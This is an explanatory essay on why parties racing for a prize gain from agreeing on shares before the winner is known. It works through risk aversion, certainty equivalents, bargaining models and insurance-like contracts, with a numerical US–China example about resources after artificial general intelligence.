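# Risk aversion and the gains from agreeing before positions are known

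## Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

An early agreement is a deal that two or more parties make before they know which of them will end up in the stronger position. In the simplest case, two rivals race for a prize of 100 units of some resource, such as money, land or computing power. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes all 100 units. While the race is still on, the rivals can agree to split the prize 50–50 whoever wins, or they can let the race decide.

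Many people in that situation would take the split. The usual explanation is risk aversion, meaning that they prefer half the prize for certain to a coin flip between everything and nothing. Economists also use risk aversion to explain insurance, and some have extended it to constitutions and redistributive taxes. But under this explanation, the gain from agreeing early depends on the rivals' preferences, and rivals who are not risk averse might see no point in a deal.

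The rivals have to agree on the split before the race ends. Until then, each can promise the other 50 units if it wins in return for 50 units if it loses. Afterward, the loser has nothing to offer, and the winner has no selfish reason to hand over half. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), compares this to house insurance in its essay *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract while the house is undamaged, but once lightning has struck, it is too late to make one.

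Economists call the moment before the uncertainty resolves *ex ante* and the moment after it *ex post*. The rival who goes on to win will wish, ex post, that it had never agreed to share. That is no sign of a mistake, any more than ten years of fire insurance without a fire would be. (For now, suppose that a court or some other enforcer holds both sides to their word.)

### What a coin flip is worth

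Each rival has an even chance of getting 100 units or 0 from the race. The *expected value* of the race is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The split gives each rival 50 either way, so its expected value is also 50. A rival who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either option.

The options can differ in *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is by a party's own standards. Here, a party's utility over resources means how good an outcome it could reach with a given quantity of them, a sense taken from the decision-theory primer *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (2024).

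Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a party prefers the option with the higher *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its chance. This makes it possible to measure a party's utility from its choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) shows how with an example about fruit, and the same steps work for the prize. Suppose 0 units have a utility of 0 and 100 units have a utility of 1. A party's utility for 50 units is then the chance of winning all 100, and nothing otherwise, that it likes exactly as much as 50 units for sure.

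Rivals will differ over whether they prefer a sure 50 units of resources or a coin flip between 100 and nothing. Their preferences depend on the shape of their utility when graphed against resources. If a party's utility is *concave* in resources, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens, because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The first 50 units might give the party 70% of the utility of 100, so it would take the sure 50, which makes it *risk-averse*. If its utility is *linear*, each unit is worth the same. Having 50 units is then exactly half as good as having 100, and the party is *risk-neutral*, meaning indifferent between the sure 50 and the flip. If its utility is *convex*, the curve starts out nearly flat and then steepens. The first 50 units might give the party only 25% of the utility of 100, so it would take the flip, which makes it *risk-seeking*.

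Concavity is the familiar case, since an agent normally spends its first resources on its best project and later ones on projects it ranks lower. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* illustrates convexity, the less familiar case, with a society of convex people who would pool all their money and give it to one member at random.

The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure amount that a party values exactly as much as the gamble. It expresses the effect of each of the three shapes as an amount of the prize. The table uses one simple curve for each shape, where r is the number of units.

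| Shape | Example of a utility curve | Utility of 50 for sure | Expected utility of the flip | Certainty equivalent of the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | √(r/100) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 25 units |
| Linear | r/100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 units |
| Convex | (r/100)² | 0.25 | 0.5 | about 71 units |

The room two rivals have for a deal is the *surplus*, which is the total to be divided minus the sum of their certainty equivalents. Two concave rivals with the curve in the table would each accept anything above 25 units, so the surplus is 50 of the 100 units. Their *acceptable range*, the set of splits that both prefer to having no agreement, covers everything between 25–75 and 75–25. Two convex rivals would each need about 71 units, which adds up to more than 100, so no split would satisfy both. Two linear rivals would each need 50, so the surplus is zero. The only split that neither would reject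 is 50–50, and neither prefers it to the race.

### Where the idea comes from

Mutual insurance is an everyday example of such an agreement. People pay into a shared fund, which pays whoever falls ill or loses a house. They don't have to be generous to join, because they don't yet know who will need the money.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock applied this reasoning to politics in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* is about a person choosing the rules by which a group will later make decisions. This person cannot predict whether they will win or lose any particular vote, so self-interest leads them towards rules that work well for someone who sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Buchanan and Tullock compare such people to players discussing the rules of a game before they play it. No player can tell which rule will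 help them in a given round, so they can all look for rules that make a good game.

A later chapter, *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, contains an early form of the claim that risk-neutral parties have no reason to agree. Suppose the group's constitution could allow votes that move income between members. A person at the constitutional stage expects sometimes to pay and sometimes to receive. Each vote gives some members what it takes from others, so the effects balance out over many votes. Reaching group decisions also takes time and effort, so a person who cared only about the balance would leave redistribution out of the constitution.

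Yet almost every society redistributes some income. Buchanan and Tullock explain this with declining marginal utility, meaning that extra income is worth less to a person in a good year than in a bad one. Because utility is concave in this way, people benefit from a rule that takes income from them in good years and gives them income in bad ones, as a kind of "income insurance". Buchanan and Tullock also describe two hunters who agree on how to share the day's catch before they set out. Without a rule, the hunter with the larger catch would probably attribute it to skill and be very reluctant to share much of it.

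Abba Lerner, an economist writing in the 1940s, used the same uncertainty to ask what is fair. He imagined a planner who must divide a fixed sum of money without knowing how much utility each person gets from income. As Stewart (2021) presents the theorem in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, an equal division gives the highest expected welfare if everyone's utility is concave and every matching of people to utility curves is equally likely. The case for equality depends on concavity, because if each person's curve were a straight line and welfare were the simple sum of utilities, every division would give the same expected total.

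In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), the economist John Harsanyi proposed a test for impartial judgements about income. The judge must choose a distribution without knowing their own place in it, with an equal chance of landing in every position. William Vickrey had made a similar argument in 1945. In Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the judge also does not know what their own tastes will be, so they must evaluate each position by the attitudes of the person who holds it.

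The philosopher John Rawls gave the device its best-known name, the *veil of ignorance*, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His parties choose principles of justice without knowing their wealth, their talents or their idea of a good life. Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about how cautious such parties would be, but both treated ignorance as a way to work out what is fair.

### Real veils and imagined ones

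The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the choice behind Rawls's veil of ignorance as a thought experiment for working out what justice requires, which gives nobody new obligations. The rivals in the race, however, actually do not know who will win, and a contract between them would bind them.

According to Econlib, Buchanan's standard example of a real veil is accident law. People know a great deal about themselves, but not whether they will one day cause an accident or suffer one. They can therefore come close to unanimity on who should pay, without pretending to be anyone else. It is less clear whether the constitution-makers in Buchanan and Tullock's work are behind a real veil. The legal scholar Vermeule (2001) treats them as hypothetical designers, and no actual convention has to match the model. But the model relies on the ordinary uncertainty that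 real people have about their own futures.

Harsanyi's test stipulates equal chances, which is contested. In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) separates the step from impartiality to ignorance from the step from ignorance to equal probabilities, and finds the second especially easy to criticise. An argument about early agreements between real rivals doesn't need that second step, because rivals can estimate their odds from evidence, and the odds may be 80–20 as easily as 50–50. Their uncertainty can also shrink as the race goes on, until one side is nearly sure of winning.

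Real rivals also know what they want and how much they mind risk. In a thought experiment, we can choose those preferences or hide them from the parties, but a treaty between two governments has to suit the preferences they already have. If the governments turn out to value resources linearly, telling them what they would choose behind a veil of ignorance that also hid their preferences won't make the treaty attractive to them.

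Real uncertainty about who will win does not guarantee a fair agreement. A rival with an 80% chance of winning will normally ask for more than half of the prize. Similarly, Buchanan and Tullock concede in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* that, on economic motives alone, members of a group that knows it is dominant would never choose rules that give everyone else an equal part in government. An early agreement can improve both parties' prospects, as each judges them, and still leave one of them with very little.

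### The claim in its strict form

If risk aversion were the only source of gains from agreeing early, it would be a precondition for early agreements, and parties without it would have no reason to make them. The version of this claim that holds up is narrower. Two parties that are linear in resources gain nothing from agreeing early, provided that four further conditions hold:

- **A fixed prize.** The total is the same whoever wins, and the same with or without an agreement. The race itself uses up nothing and destroys nothing.
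- **Shared odds.** Both parties put the same number on each side's chance of winning.
- **The same use for resources.** Both parties want the same things from the prize, and a unit is worth as much to a party if it wins as if it loses.
- **Free bargaining later.** If some exchange would benefit both parties after the race, they can still make it then, at no cost and with no risk that the talks fail.

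Any agreement about the prize sets how much each rival gets if the first one wins and how much each gets if the second one wins. The two amounts add up to 100 in either case, so if the rivals agree on the odds, their expected amounts also add up to 100, just as they do without an agreement. A linear party cares only about its expected amount. If an agreement raises one side's expected amount, it lowers the other's equally, and the side that would lose refuses. This holds at any odds. If the chances are 80–20, the only split that neither linear rival would reject is 80–20. The rivals also lose nothing by waiting, since any other exchange that would help them both is still available after the race.

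The question matters for advanced AI because the prize may be very large. Forethought considers a case in which either the United States or China gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. Some contenders, including AI systems and people with far-reaching moral aims, may value even so large a prize linearly, and under the strict conditions they would have no reason to agree in advance to share it.

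Under the strict claim, however, rivals with linear utility are indifferent between racing and one particular split, so even a very small departure from the conditions can give them a preference. If drawing up the contract used up one unit of the 100-unit prize, each rival would get 49.5 from an even split and would prefer to race. If the race used up that unit instead, each would expect 49.5 from racing and would prefer to split. Real contests seldom meet all the conditions at once, and the following sections relax them in turn, beginning with linearity.

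## Why risk-averse parties gain from an early split

Suppose the two rivals racing for 100 units are both risk-averse, and the four other conditions of the strict claim still hold. Unless one of them is certain to win, they can find a split that both prefer to the race.

The proof uses *Jensen's inequality*, a theorem about curved functions. A party with concave utility gets more utility from receiving a gamble's average for sure than from taking the gamble. In symbols, u(E[R]) > E[u(R)], where R is the uncertain amount of resources, E takes the average and u is the party's utility. This holds because a straight line between any two points on a concave curve runs below the curve. The expected utility of a coin flip between 0 and 100 units is the midpoint of the line joining the curve's points at 0 and 100, and the utility of 50 units for sure is the point on the curve directly above that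 midpoint.

Now suppose the first rival has an 80% chance of winning. On average it gets 80 units from the race, and the other rival gets 20. An 80–20 split guarantees each rival its average, so both prefer it to the gamble. This works at any odds, because the two averages always add up to the 100 units available.

Both rivals would accept less than their average payoffs in exchange for certainty. The gap between a gamble's average and its certainty equivalent is the *risk premium*, which Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of a 1964 article, also calls the insurance premium. When the rivals agree on the odds of a fixed prize, the surplus equals the sum of their risk premiums. An early split removes a risk without adding resources, and the surplus measures how much the two sides together would have paid to avoid that risk.

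The surplus also depends on how far apart the winner and the loser would end up. In an example from Forethought, two parties with square-root utility face a gamble in which one will get 100 units and the other 25, with equal chances of either outcome. Each values the gamble at 56.25 units, while splitting the total evenly would guarantee each 62.5. The combined surplus is 12.5 units, a tenth of the total. If the winner took all 125 units, the surplus would be half the total.

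Lawsuits follow a similar pattern in a model by Hylton (2023). According to a summary in the magazine Research Features, two litigants with the same information always settle if both are risk-averse, but may not if one is risk-seeking.

### Two great powers and 10,000 units

In Forethought's numerical example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Whichever gains a decisive advantage will control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of utility. One unit has a utility of 0, 100 units have 2, and 10,000 units have 4, so going from 1 unit to 100 is as big an improvement as going from 100 to 10,000.

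If p is the chance that the United States wins, its expected utility from the race is 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p. Its certainty equivalent is the amount with a utility of 4p, which is 10⁴ᵖ units. China's is 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ units. At even odds, both are 10², or 100 units, so each power would accept any certain amount over 100 units in place of an even chance at 10,000. Under an even split, each gets 5,000. The surplus is the full 10,000 units minus the two certainty equivalents, or 9,800 units.

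| Chance that the US wins | US certainty equivalent | China's certainty equivalent | Surplus, as a share of the total | Acceptable range for the US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% | 1% to 99% |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 84% | 16% to 99.9% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% | 40% to 99.97% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% | 63% to 99.98% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% | 91% to 99.99% |

As the odds move away from even, the surplus shrinks and the stronger side needs a larger share. Even so, the United States would accept half of everything until its chance of winning, p, reached about 92%, because 5,000 units have a utility of 3.7 and the race has an expected utility of 4p. The same is true of China, so both would accept an even split as long as the United States' chance was between about 8% and 92%. But a power with a 90% chance would probably bargain for well over half, since both sides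 would accept any split that gave it between 40% and nearly everything.

These numbers depend heavily on the single unit that the loser keeps. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as holdings approach zero, so both powers will give up a great deal to avoid ending up there. If the loser kept 100 units, each power's certainty equivalent at even odds would rise from 100 to 1,000, and the surplus would drop to about 80%. If the loser kept nothing, its utility would be minus infinity, and either power would swap the race for any sure amount, however small. The example illustrates the mechanism, but 98% is not an estimate of what real powers would gain.

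### How much concavity it takes

To see how the surplus depends on the degree of risk aversion, let a party's utility from x units be x¹⁻ᵍ, where g, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is at least 0 and below 1. The utility curve is a straight line at g = 0 and the square-root curve at g = 0.5. Let the prize be W units, with nothing for the loser.

Losing adds nothing to a party's expected utility, so the race is worth p × W¹⁻ᵍ to a party with chance p. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount with that same utility. Solving for it gives pᵏ × W, where k = 1/(1 − g). The other party's certainty equivalent is (1 − p)ᵏ × W, which leaves

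Surplus = W × (1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ).

At even odds, this gives the same surplus as before, which is zero for rivals with linear utility (k = 1) and half the prize for rivals with square-root utility (k = 2).

| g | k | Surplus at 50–50 odds | Surplus at 90–10 odds | Highest chance of winning at which a party accepts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 7% | 3% | 54% |
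| 0.25 | 1.33 | 21% | 8% | 59% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 2 | 50% | 18% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 88% | 34% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 99.8% | 65% | 93% |

The surplus grows smoothly from zero as risk aversion increases, so even slightly risk-averse parties have something to gain from a deal. But their gain is small: parties with g = 0.1 and 90–10 odds have only 3% of the prize to bargain over. If negotiating and policing the agreement used up more than that, they would be better off racing.

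### Why waiting costs something

Rivals who know that a deal would help them might still prefer to wait to see how the race develops. They can share the prize later on much the same terms if the race stays close, and at least one of them will be glad to have waited if it doesn't.

On average, though, waiting makes the surplus smaller. The argument starts with the fact that shared odds do not drift in a predictable direction. If both rivals expected to put the first one's chance at 60% tomorrow, they would already put it at 60% today. News can move the odds either way, but today's figure is the average of tomorrow's possible figures. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a *martingale*.

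For parties with square-root utility, the surplus formula simplifies to 2p(1 − p) of the prize. At even odds, that is 50 units out of 100. If tomorrow's news will move the first rival's chance of winning to either 80% or 20%, the surplus will be 32 units either way, so waiting for the news reduces the surplus by 18 units.

When the odds start out lopsided, news can raise or lower the surplus. Suppose a chance of 80% is equally likely to fall to 70% or rise to 90%. The fall would raise the surplus from 32 units to 42, and the rise would cut it to 18. The average of the two is 30, so the rivals still expect to lose 2 units by waiting.

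This happens because the surplus is a concave function of the odds, so Jensen's inequality applies a second time. A party's expected utility from the race rises linearly with its chance of winning. Converting that utility back into resources requires the inverse of the utility curve, and the inverse of a rising concave curve is convex. Each party's certainty equivalent is therefore convex in the odds, and so is the sum of the two. Since the surplus is a fixed total minus that sum, it is concave. The result holds for every concave utility curve, and the two parties' curves can differ.

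If the parties have linear utility, reversing the straight line gives another straight line, so an early split yields no surplus whatever they later learn, and they lose nothing by waiting.

Suppose that the rivals plan to wait for the news and then agree on 80–20 or 20–80, depending on whom it favours. Today, that plan gives each of them an even chance of getting 80 units or 20. If they agreed on 50–50 now, each would get the average of those outcomes for certain. Forethought points out that a treaty with an expiry date has a similar weakness. If one side has pulled ahead by the time they renegotiate, the new terms will reflect its lead, and much of the original gain will disappear.

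The side that is ahead might still prefer to wait. In the logarithmic example, suppose the United States' chance is 80% and the two powers always divide the surplus equally. A deal today would give the United States 5,789 units. If its chance were then equally likely to move to 90% or 70%, a later deal would give it 6,989 or 5,308 units. It values that prospect at about 6,091 units, so it would rather wait.

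China would get 4,211 units from a deal today and values waiting at only 3,759, so it can give up as much as 452 units to get that deal. The United States needs only about 301 to agree. Forethought argues more generally that delay would destroy part of the surplus, so the weaker side can offer that part to the stronger one as a side payment.

### Bargaining before the news arrives

Whether bargainers would agree early depends on how they bargain. *Bargaining over Risky Assets* (Yıldız, 2002) studies two risk-averse parties whose assets will pay out on a fixed date. By waiting, they lose no interest or resources, only the chance to insure each other, as news about the payouts comes in. On each date one party makes an offer, which the other must accept or reject right away. If the parties can write contracts that cover all the relevant events, agreeing immediately is always an equilibrium,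 meaning that neither party could do better by changing its own strategy. Under some further conditions it is the only possible outcome.

In one example, a small version of the race, a prize of 4 units will go to one of two parties with square-root utility, each equally likely to win. Each would therefore accept 1 unit for sure. If they take turns making offers, the party who makes the last offer before the result can demand 3 units and leave the other with 1. Both can foresee this, so they agree on the same terms even if they settle much earlier. Early agreement can therefore give one side the whole surplus. If chance decides who makes each offer, they agree immediately, and the terms approach 2 units each as the number of rounds grows.

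Yıldız also shows why the offers have to expire. Suppose one rival offers to share the prize and leaves the offer open until the race is over. The other rival can wait for the result, accept if it has lost and refuse if it has won. The first rival would then share its winnings and get nothing in return, so it makes no offer.

### News that destroys insurance

Economists call the loss from waiting the *Hirshleifer effect*. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community whose only good is corn. Next year's harvest depends on which of two states of the world occurs. Some people will have plenty of corn in the first state, and others in the second. They can trade claims in advance so that everyone has something to eat either way.

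Suppose someone knows which state is coming and could announce it before trading opens. After the announcement, claims on the other state would be worthless, and the people who held them would have nothing to trade. Nobody knows beforehand who those people will be. In a community that can trade corn but can't change how much it grows, risk-averse people would therefore pay the informed person to keep quiet. Similarly, if two rivals in a race had not yet made a deal, a reliable public forecast of the winner would leave the expected loser with nothing to trade.

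Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, extended the result to competitive markets in which the whole economy's demand matches that of a single person who owns all its wealth. In such an economy, better information makes everyone worse off.

Secret information is different, because its owner can profit from it. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, each person will have 200 units of corn in the first state and 80 in the second. A person who secretly learns that the first state is coming can sell their claim to the 80 units, which they know will be worthless, at the going price and end up with about 333 units. The profit comes entirely from the other traders. Rivals in a race have a similar incentive to find out privately whether they are ahead, even though both would do better to agree before either knows.

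This assumes that the news has no other use. Hirshleifer notes that people who can also change what they produce may gain from an early announcement, and that this gain must be weighed against the lost insurance. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003) model both effects in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, and call the benefit of making better decisions the "Blackwell effect". *The Two Faces of Information*, a 2021 working paper, makes a similar comparison for public news, which helps people prepare for shocks on their own but leaves them less able to insure one another. The gain from better decisions can be larger or smaller than the loss of insurance.

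If the parties in a race for future resources wait to make a deal, they could learn what those resources are good for, or what they themselves want. Forethought regards this as the main objection to early deals, since people may sign away resources before they understand what they are giving up.

The objection is weaker if the parties agree on shares first and learn more afterward. In Hirshleifer's model, people who have already traded no longer have a reason to avoid the news. Forethought suggests limiting early deals to who owns what and leaving decisions about how to use the resources until later. This limit would not protect a party that had misjudged its own utility curve. A government might accept a tenth of all future resources because it couldn't imagine a use for more, and later discover one.

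A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, an online summary of Forethought's essay, questions whether the parties need an early contract. The commenter proposes that some kinds of agents could wait until everything is known and then give each other what they would have agreed to beforehand. But few governments or companies would rely on a winning rival to hand over resources it had never promised.

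### When both sides expect to win

So far the rivals have agreed on the odds. Suppose instead that each believes it has a 60% chance of winning. At least one must be wrong, but neither can persuade the other.

Rivals with linear utility would each demand at least 60 units, so no fixed split of a 100-unit prize can satisfy both. Rivals with square-root utility would each demand 0.6², or 36%, of the prize. Their demands total 72 units, leaving 28 to bargain over. In the logarithmic example, each power would demand only about 251 of the 10,000 units.

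Risk aversion therefore leaves room for some overconfidence. If both rivals are equally confident, they can agree on a fixed split as long as each would still accept half. The last column of the table for g gives the highest confidence at which they would. Rivals with square-root utility can agree until each puts its own chance at 71%, and at g = 0.25 the limit is 59%. The two powers with logarithmic utility could both be about 92% confident.

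Spier and Prescott (2019), in *Contracting on Litigation*, cite evidence that overconfidence is common and lasting. In one study of litigators, more experienced lawyers were as overconfident as the others, and their confidence did not fade as the trial approached. The economist David Dickinson measured beliefs and risk preferences in a laboratory bargaining experiment. The average participant was risk-averse and optimistic, and optimism had the larger effect on the bargaining.

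That result suggests that risk aversion may not always be enough. However, laboratory stakes are usually small, and most people's utility is close to linear over small sums. The insurance motive should be stronger when the loser could lose nearly everything.

Bargaining theorists have long used optimism to explain why talks fail. *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) begins with two risk-neutral players dividing a dollar. If they don't agree today, the dollar will shrink tomorrow, say to 80 cents, and after that it will be worthless. Each player is certain of making tomorrow's final offer, and so of taking everything left. Both therefore demand at least 80 cents today, so they don't reach a deal.

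Yildiz then shows that optimism can stop causing delay if it lasts long enough. When both players know they will stay optimistic for many rounds, they also know a dispute could last a long time while the dollar shrinks. The right to make the next offer is then worth little, and they agree at once.

This theorem gives little reason to expect rivals in a race to agree. It applies when the players are optimistic about their shares of a later agreement. Yildiz notes that they may never agree if each is optimistic about an outside option, which it can take without the other's consent. A decisive advantage is such an option, since the winner can keep the prize without the loser's permission.

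Disagreement about the odds also weakens the case against waiting. The argument that the surplus shrinks on average assumes that both rivals use the same odds. An overconfident rival expects the news to prove it right and make the other side more modest, so it may hold out for better terms. Its opponent may do the same because it expects the opposite news.

### Insurance and betting in one contract

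Rivals who disagree about the odds can do better than a fixed split by agreeing that the winner will get a larger share than the loser. Each side likes this clause because it expects to benefit.

Suppose two rivals with square-root utility each put their own chance of winning at 60%. The best contract that treats them equally gives the winner about 69 units and the loser about 31. Each rival values this contract as much as a guaranteed 52 units, compared with 50 for an even split and 36 for the race. In general, if each rival's confidence is q, the best ratio of the winner's share to the loser's is (q/(1 − q))^(1/g).

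For the logarithmic powers, g is effectively 1, so the winner's share equals each side's confidence. If both were 95% confident, the winner would keep 9,500 units and the loser would get 500. No fixed split would satisfy them both, yet each would value this contract at about 8,200 units and the race at only 6,310. They could find a deal they both preferred to the race until both were about 99.99% sure of winning. With a flexible contract, overconfidence mostly reduces the loser's share and rarely prevents a deal.

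Litigants write contracts like this before going to court. Spier and Prescott describe a car accident case in which the parties had agreed that the defendant would pay 75% of any award, so the defendant paid just under $94,000 of the $125,000 the jury awarded. In a medical malpractice case, the parties had agreed in advance on a minimum and maximum payment, which cut a $30 million award to $5.3 million. In Spier and Prescott's model, such contracts combine insurance with a bet on the verdict. The payment depends less on the verdict when the parties are more risk-averse or their beliefs are closer together, and the formula for the race has the same two properties.

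Spier and Prescott also find that fewer cases settle when litigants can pass their risks to outside investors, because a trial is then less risky for them. Two companies competing for a market might be able to buy such protection, but if two powers were competing for nearly all future resources, nobody else would be rich enough to insure the loser.

As the rivals become less risk-averse, g falls towards zero and the winner's share in their best contract rises towards 100%. Risk-neutral rivals who each expect to win would rather bet than insure. A winner-takes-all race is the largest bet they can make with the prize, and they might want to stake other property on the result too. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) gives an example with two risk-neutral people, Ann and Bill, who have a dollar each. Ann thinks the chance that oil will cost more than $100 a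 barrel in a year is two-thirds, and Bill thinks it is one-third. Both are happy to bet their whole dollar on the price.

Gilboa and colleagues doubt that such a bet is a real improvement, because Ann and Bill cannot both be right. They propose also requiring that there be some single set of odds at which everyone involved would still want the trade. The oil bet fails this test because any odds that favour Ann work against Bill. They contrast it with a deal between an inventor who is 90% sure her company will succeed and an investor who puts the chance at 30%. The investor provides the $1 million that the inventor doesn't want to risk herself, in return for half of the profit. This deal passes because both would still want it if they shared the inventor's odds.

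The contract between the square-root rivals also passes. Both would prefer its 69–31 terms to the race if they knew the first rival's true chance of winning was 50%, or anything else between about 23% and 77%. Linear rivals have no such range, because no contract over a fixed prize can benefit them both when they agree on the odds.

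## What changes when one or both parties value resources linearly

In the example of the 10,000-unit race, both the United States and China had logarithmic utility. Either could instead have linear utility, or convex utility such as x², where x is the number of units it holds. Suppose that the odds are even and that the loser still falls back to 1 unit. The race then leaves 10,001 units in total, so let a deal divide 10,001 units as well. (Forethought divides 10,000, which would leave two linear powers one unit short of what the race offers them.)

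A power with linear utility values the race at its average, 5,000.5 units, and one with logarithmic utility values it at 100 units. For a power with utility x², the race has an expected utility of about half of 10,000², the same as a sure 10,000/√2, or about 7,071 units.

| First and second power | Certainty equivalents | Surplus | Acceptable range for the first power's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic and logarithmic | 100 and 100 | 9,801 | 1% to 99% |
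| Linear and logarithmic | 5,000.5 and 100 | 4,900.5 | 50% to 99% |
| Convex and logarithmic | 7,071 and 100 | 2,830 | 71% to 99% |
| Linear and linear | 5,000.5 and 5,000.5 | 0 | 50% only |
| Convex and linear | 7,071 and 5,000.5 | −2,071 | none |
| Convex and convex | 7,071 and 7,071 | −4,141 | none |

As in the 100-unit race, two linear powers have no surplus, and two convex powers can't find a split that suits them both.

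### One risk-averse party is enough

Forethought describes deals over shares as depending on both parties being risk-averse. The table shows that this condition is stronger than necessary. A linear power is indifferent to risk, but it will still sign a deal with a logarithmic rival, because the rival will accept less than its expected share to avoid the risk. If the linear power takes 7,000 units and the logarithmic power takes 3,001, the linear power gets about 2,000 more than it would expect from the race, and the logarithmic power gets 30 times its certainty equivalent.

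The same argument works for any concave curve and any odds short of certainty. The risk-averse party prefers its average payoff from the race, minus a fee, to the race itself as long as the fee is smaller than its risk premium. The linear party gets its own average payoff plus the fee. The surplus is therefore the risk-averse party's risk premium, which may be small. If the winner takes everything, the odds are even and the risk-averse party has a coefficient g of 0.1, the surplus is just under 4% of the prize, half the surplus that two such parties would have.

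When only one party values resources linearly, the surplus peaks at about 6,500 units, when the logarithmic power has a 76% chance of winning, rather than at even odds. A logarithmic power with a 90% chance would average about 9,000 units from the race but would settle for 3,981. Its linear rival expects only about 1,001 units from the race and could get up to 6,020 from a deal. If the linear power is the 90% favourite instead, the surplus is just under 1,000, because the logarithmic power has much less to insure.

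A risk-averse party can sometimes reach a deal even with a convex one. The convex power in the table needs 2,071 units more than its average to give up the gamble. The logarithmic power can provide this, since it would accept 4,901 units less than its own average. A less risk-averse party might not be willing to give up enough. In a winner-takes-all race at even odds, a party needs a g of at least about 0.44 to reach a deal with a rival whose utility is x². *Optimal Allocations with Distortion Risk Measures and Mixed Risk Attitudes* (Ghossoub, Ren and Wang, 2025) uses a different model, in which attitudes to risk come from the way parties weight probabilities, and also finds that the best arrangement depends on whether the risk aversion or the risk seeking is stronger.

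The extreme case is the exponential agent in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, whose utility doubles with every extra unit. Losing one unit is as bad for this agent as having its chance of winning halved, so it would demand 9,999 units to give up an even chance at 10,000. That would leave 2 units for the logarithmic power, which needs 100.

### Who gets the gain

When a power with linear utility and one with logarithmic utility split a fixed prize, neither bears any risk afterward. This is a case of the *mutuality principle*, a central result in the theory that *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (Aase, 2022) reviews. Under an efficient agreement, each party's amount depends only on the total, not on who had bad luck. If the total is the same whoever wins, each party's amount can be too.

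The two powers still have to agree on a price. The one that values resources linearly could end up with anything from 50% to 99% of the total, and their utility curves don't determine what share within that range it gets. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, reached a similar conclusion about insurance companies that trade risks with one another. If the companies all take the market price as given, they will generally miss some trades that would benefit everyone involved. To find all such trades, they have to negotiate. *Optimal Risk Exchanges* summarizes Borch's results by noting that the companies' utility functions determine the form of the agreement, while its exact terms remain open to bargaining.

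The risk-averse side usually bargains from a weak position. John Nash's bargaining solution, a standard prediction, picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility. Two logarithmic powers at even odds would divide the total equally. If one of them valued resources linearly instead, it would get about 8,621 units and the logarithmic power about 1,380. The logarithmic power gains so much from its first few hundred units that it has little reason to hold out for more.

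Other bargaining rules would divide the surplus differently. If the powers divided it equally, the logarithmic one would get about 2,550 units. If either could make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Yıldız's model, it could take almost the entire surplus. Under each of these rules, the linear power gets at least as many units as it would expect from the race. It can therefore have a strong motive to agree early, and the same would hold for an AI system with linear utility that faced risk-averse people.

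### When the size of the prize is uncertain

A split can remove the risk of losing a race, but the total to be divided may still turn out to be large or small, so the amount at least one party receives must vary with it.

In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob do not know whether hugely valuable resources, such as permits to capture part of the Sun's energy, will come up for private auction. There will be either 200 units in total or 20, with equal chances, and each of them will own half. Annie is risk-neutral, so she values her position at its average, 55 units. Bob has logarithmic utility, so an even chance of 100 or 10 units is worth only 31.6 units to him.

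Annie can sell Bob insurance. He agrees to pay her 30 units if the total is large, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it is small.

| | Large total (200) | Small total (20) | Value to its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Bob's average falls from 55 units to 44, but he is better off by his own standards because his bad outcome is less bad. Annie's share now depends more on the total, which she doesn't mind because she values resources linearly. Farmers make a similar trade when they sell their wheat before the harvest to a speculator, who takes on the risk that the price will fall in return for a higher expected profit.

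This trade depends on a difference in risk aversion. If Annie also had logarithmic utility, neither party could gain by insuring the other, because both would be rich or poor at the same time and equally averse to the risk. Two rivals in a race can insure each other even if both have logarithmic utility, because one wins when the other loses.

An efficient contract insures Bob fully, giving him the same amount in both outcomes. Both people must end up willing to swap units between the two outcomes at the same rate, because otherwise they could both gain from another trade. Annie will always swap one unit for one, since the outcomes are equally likely. Bob is initially willing to give up as many as ten units from the large total for one more unit in the small one. His rate falls as he trades, and it reaches one for one only when he has the same amount either way.

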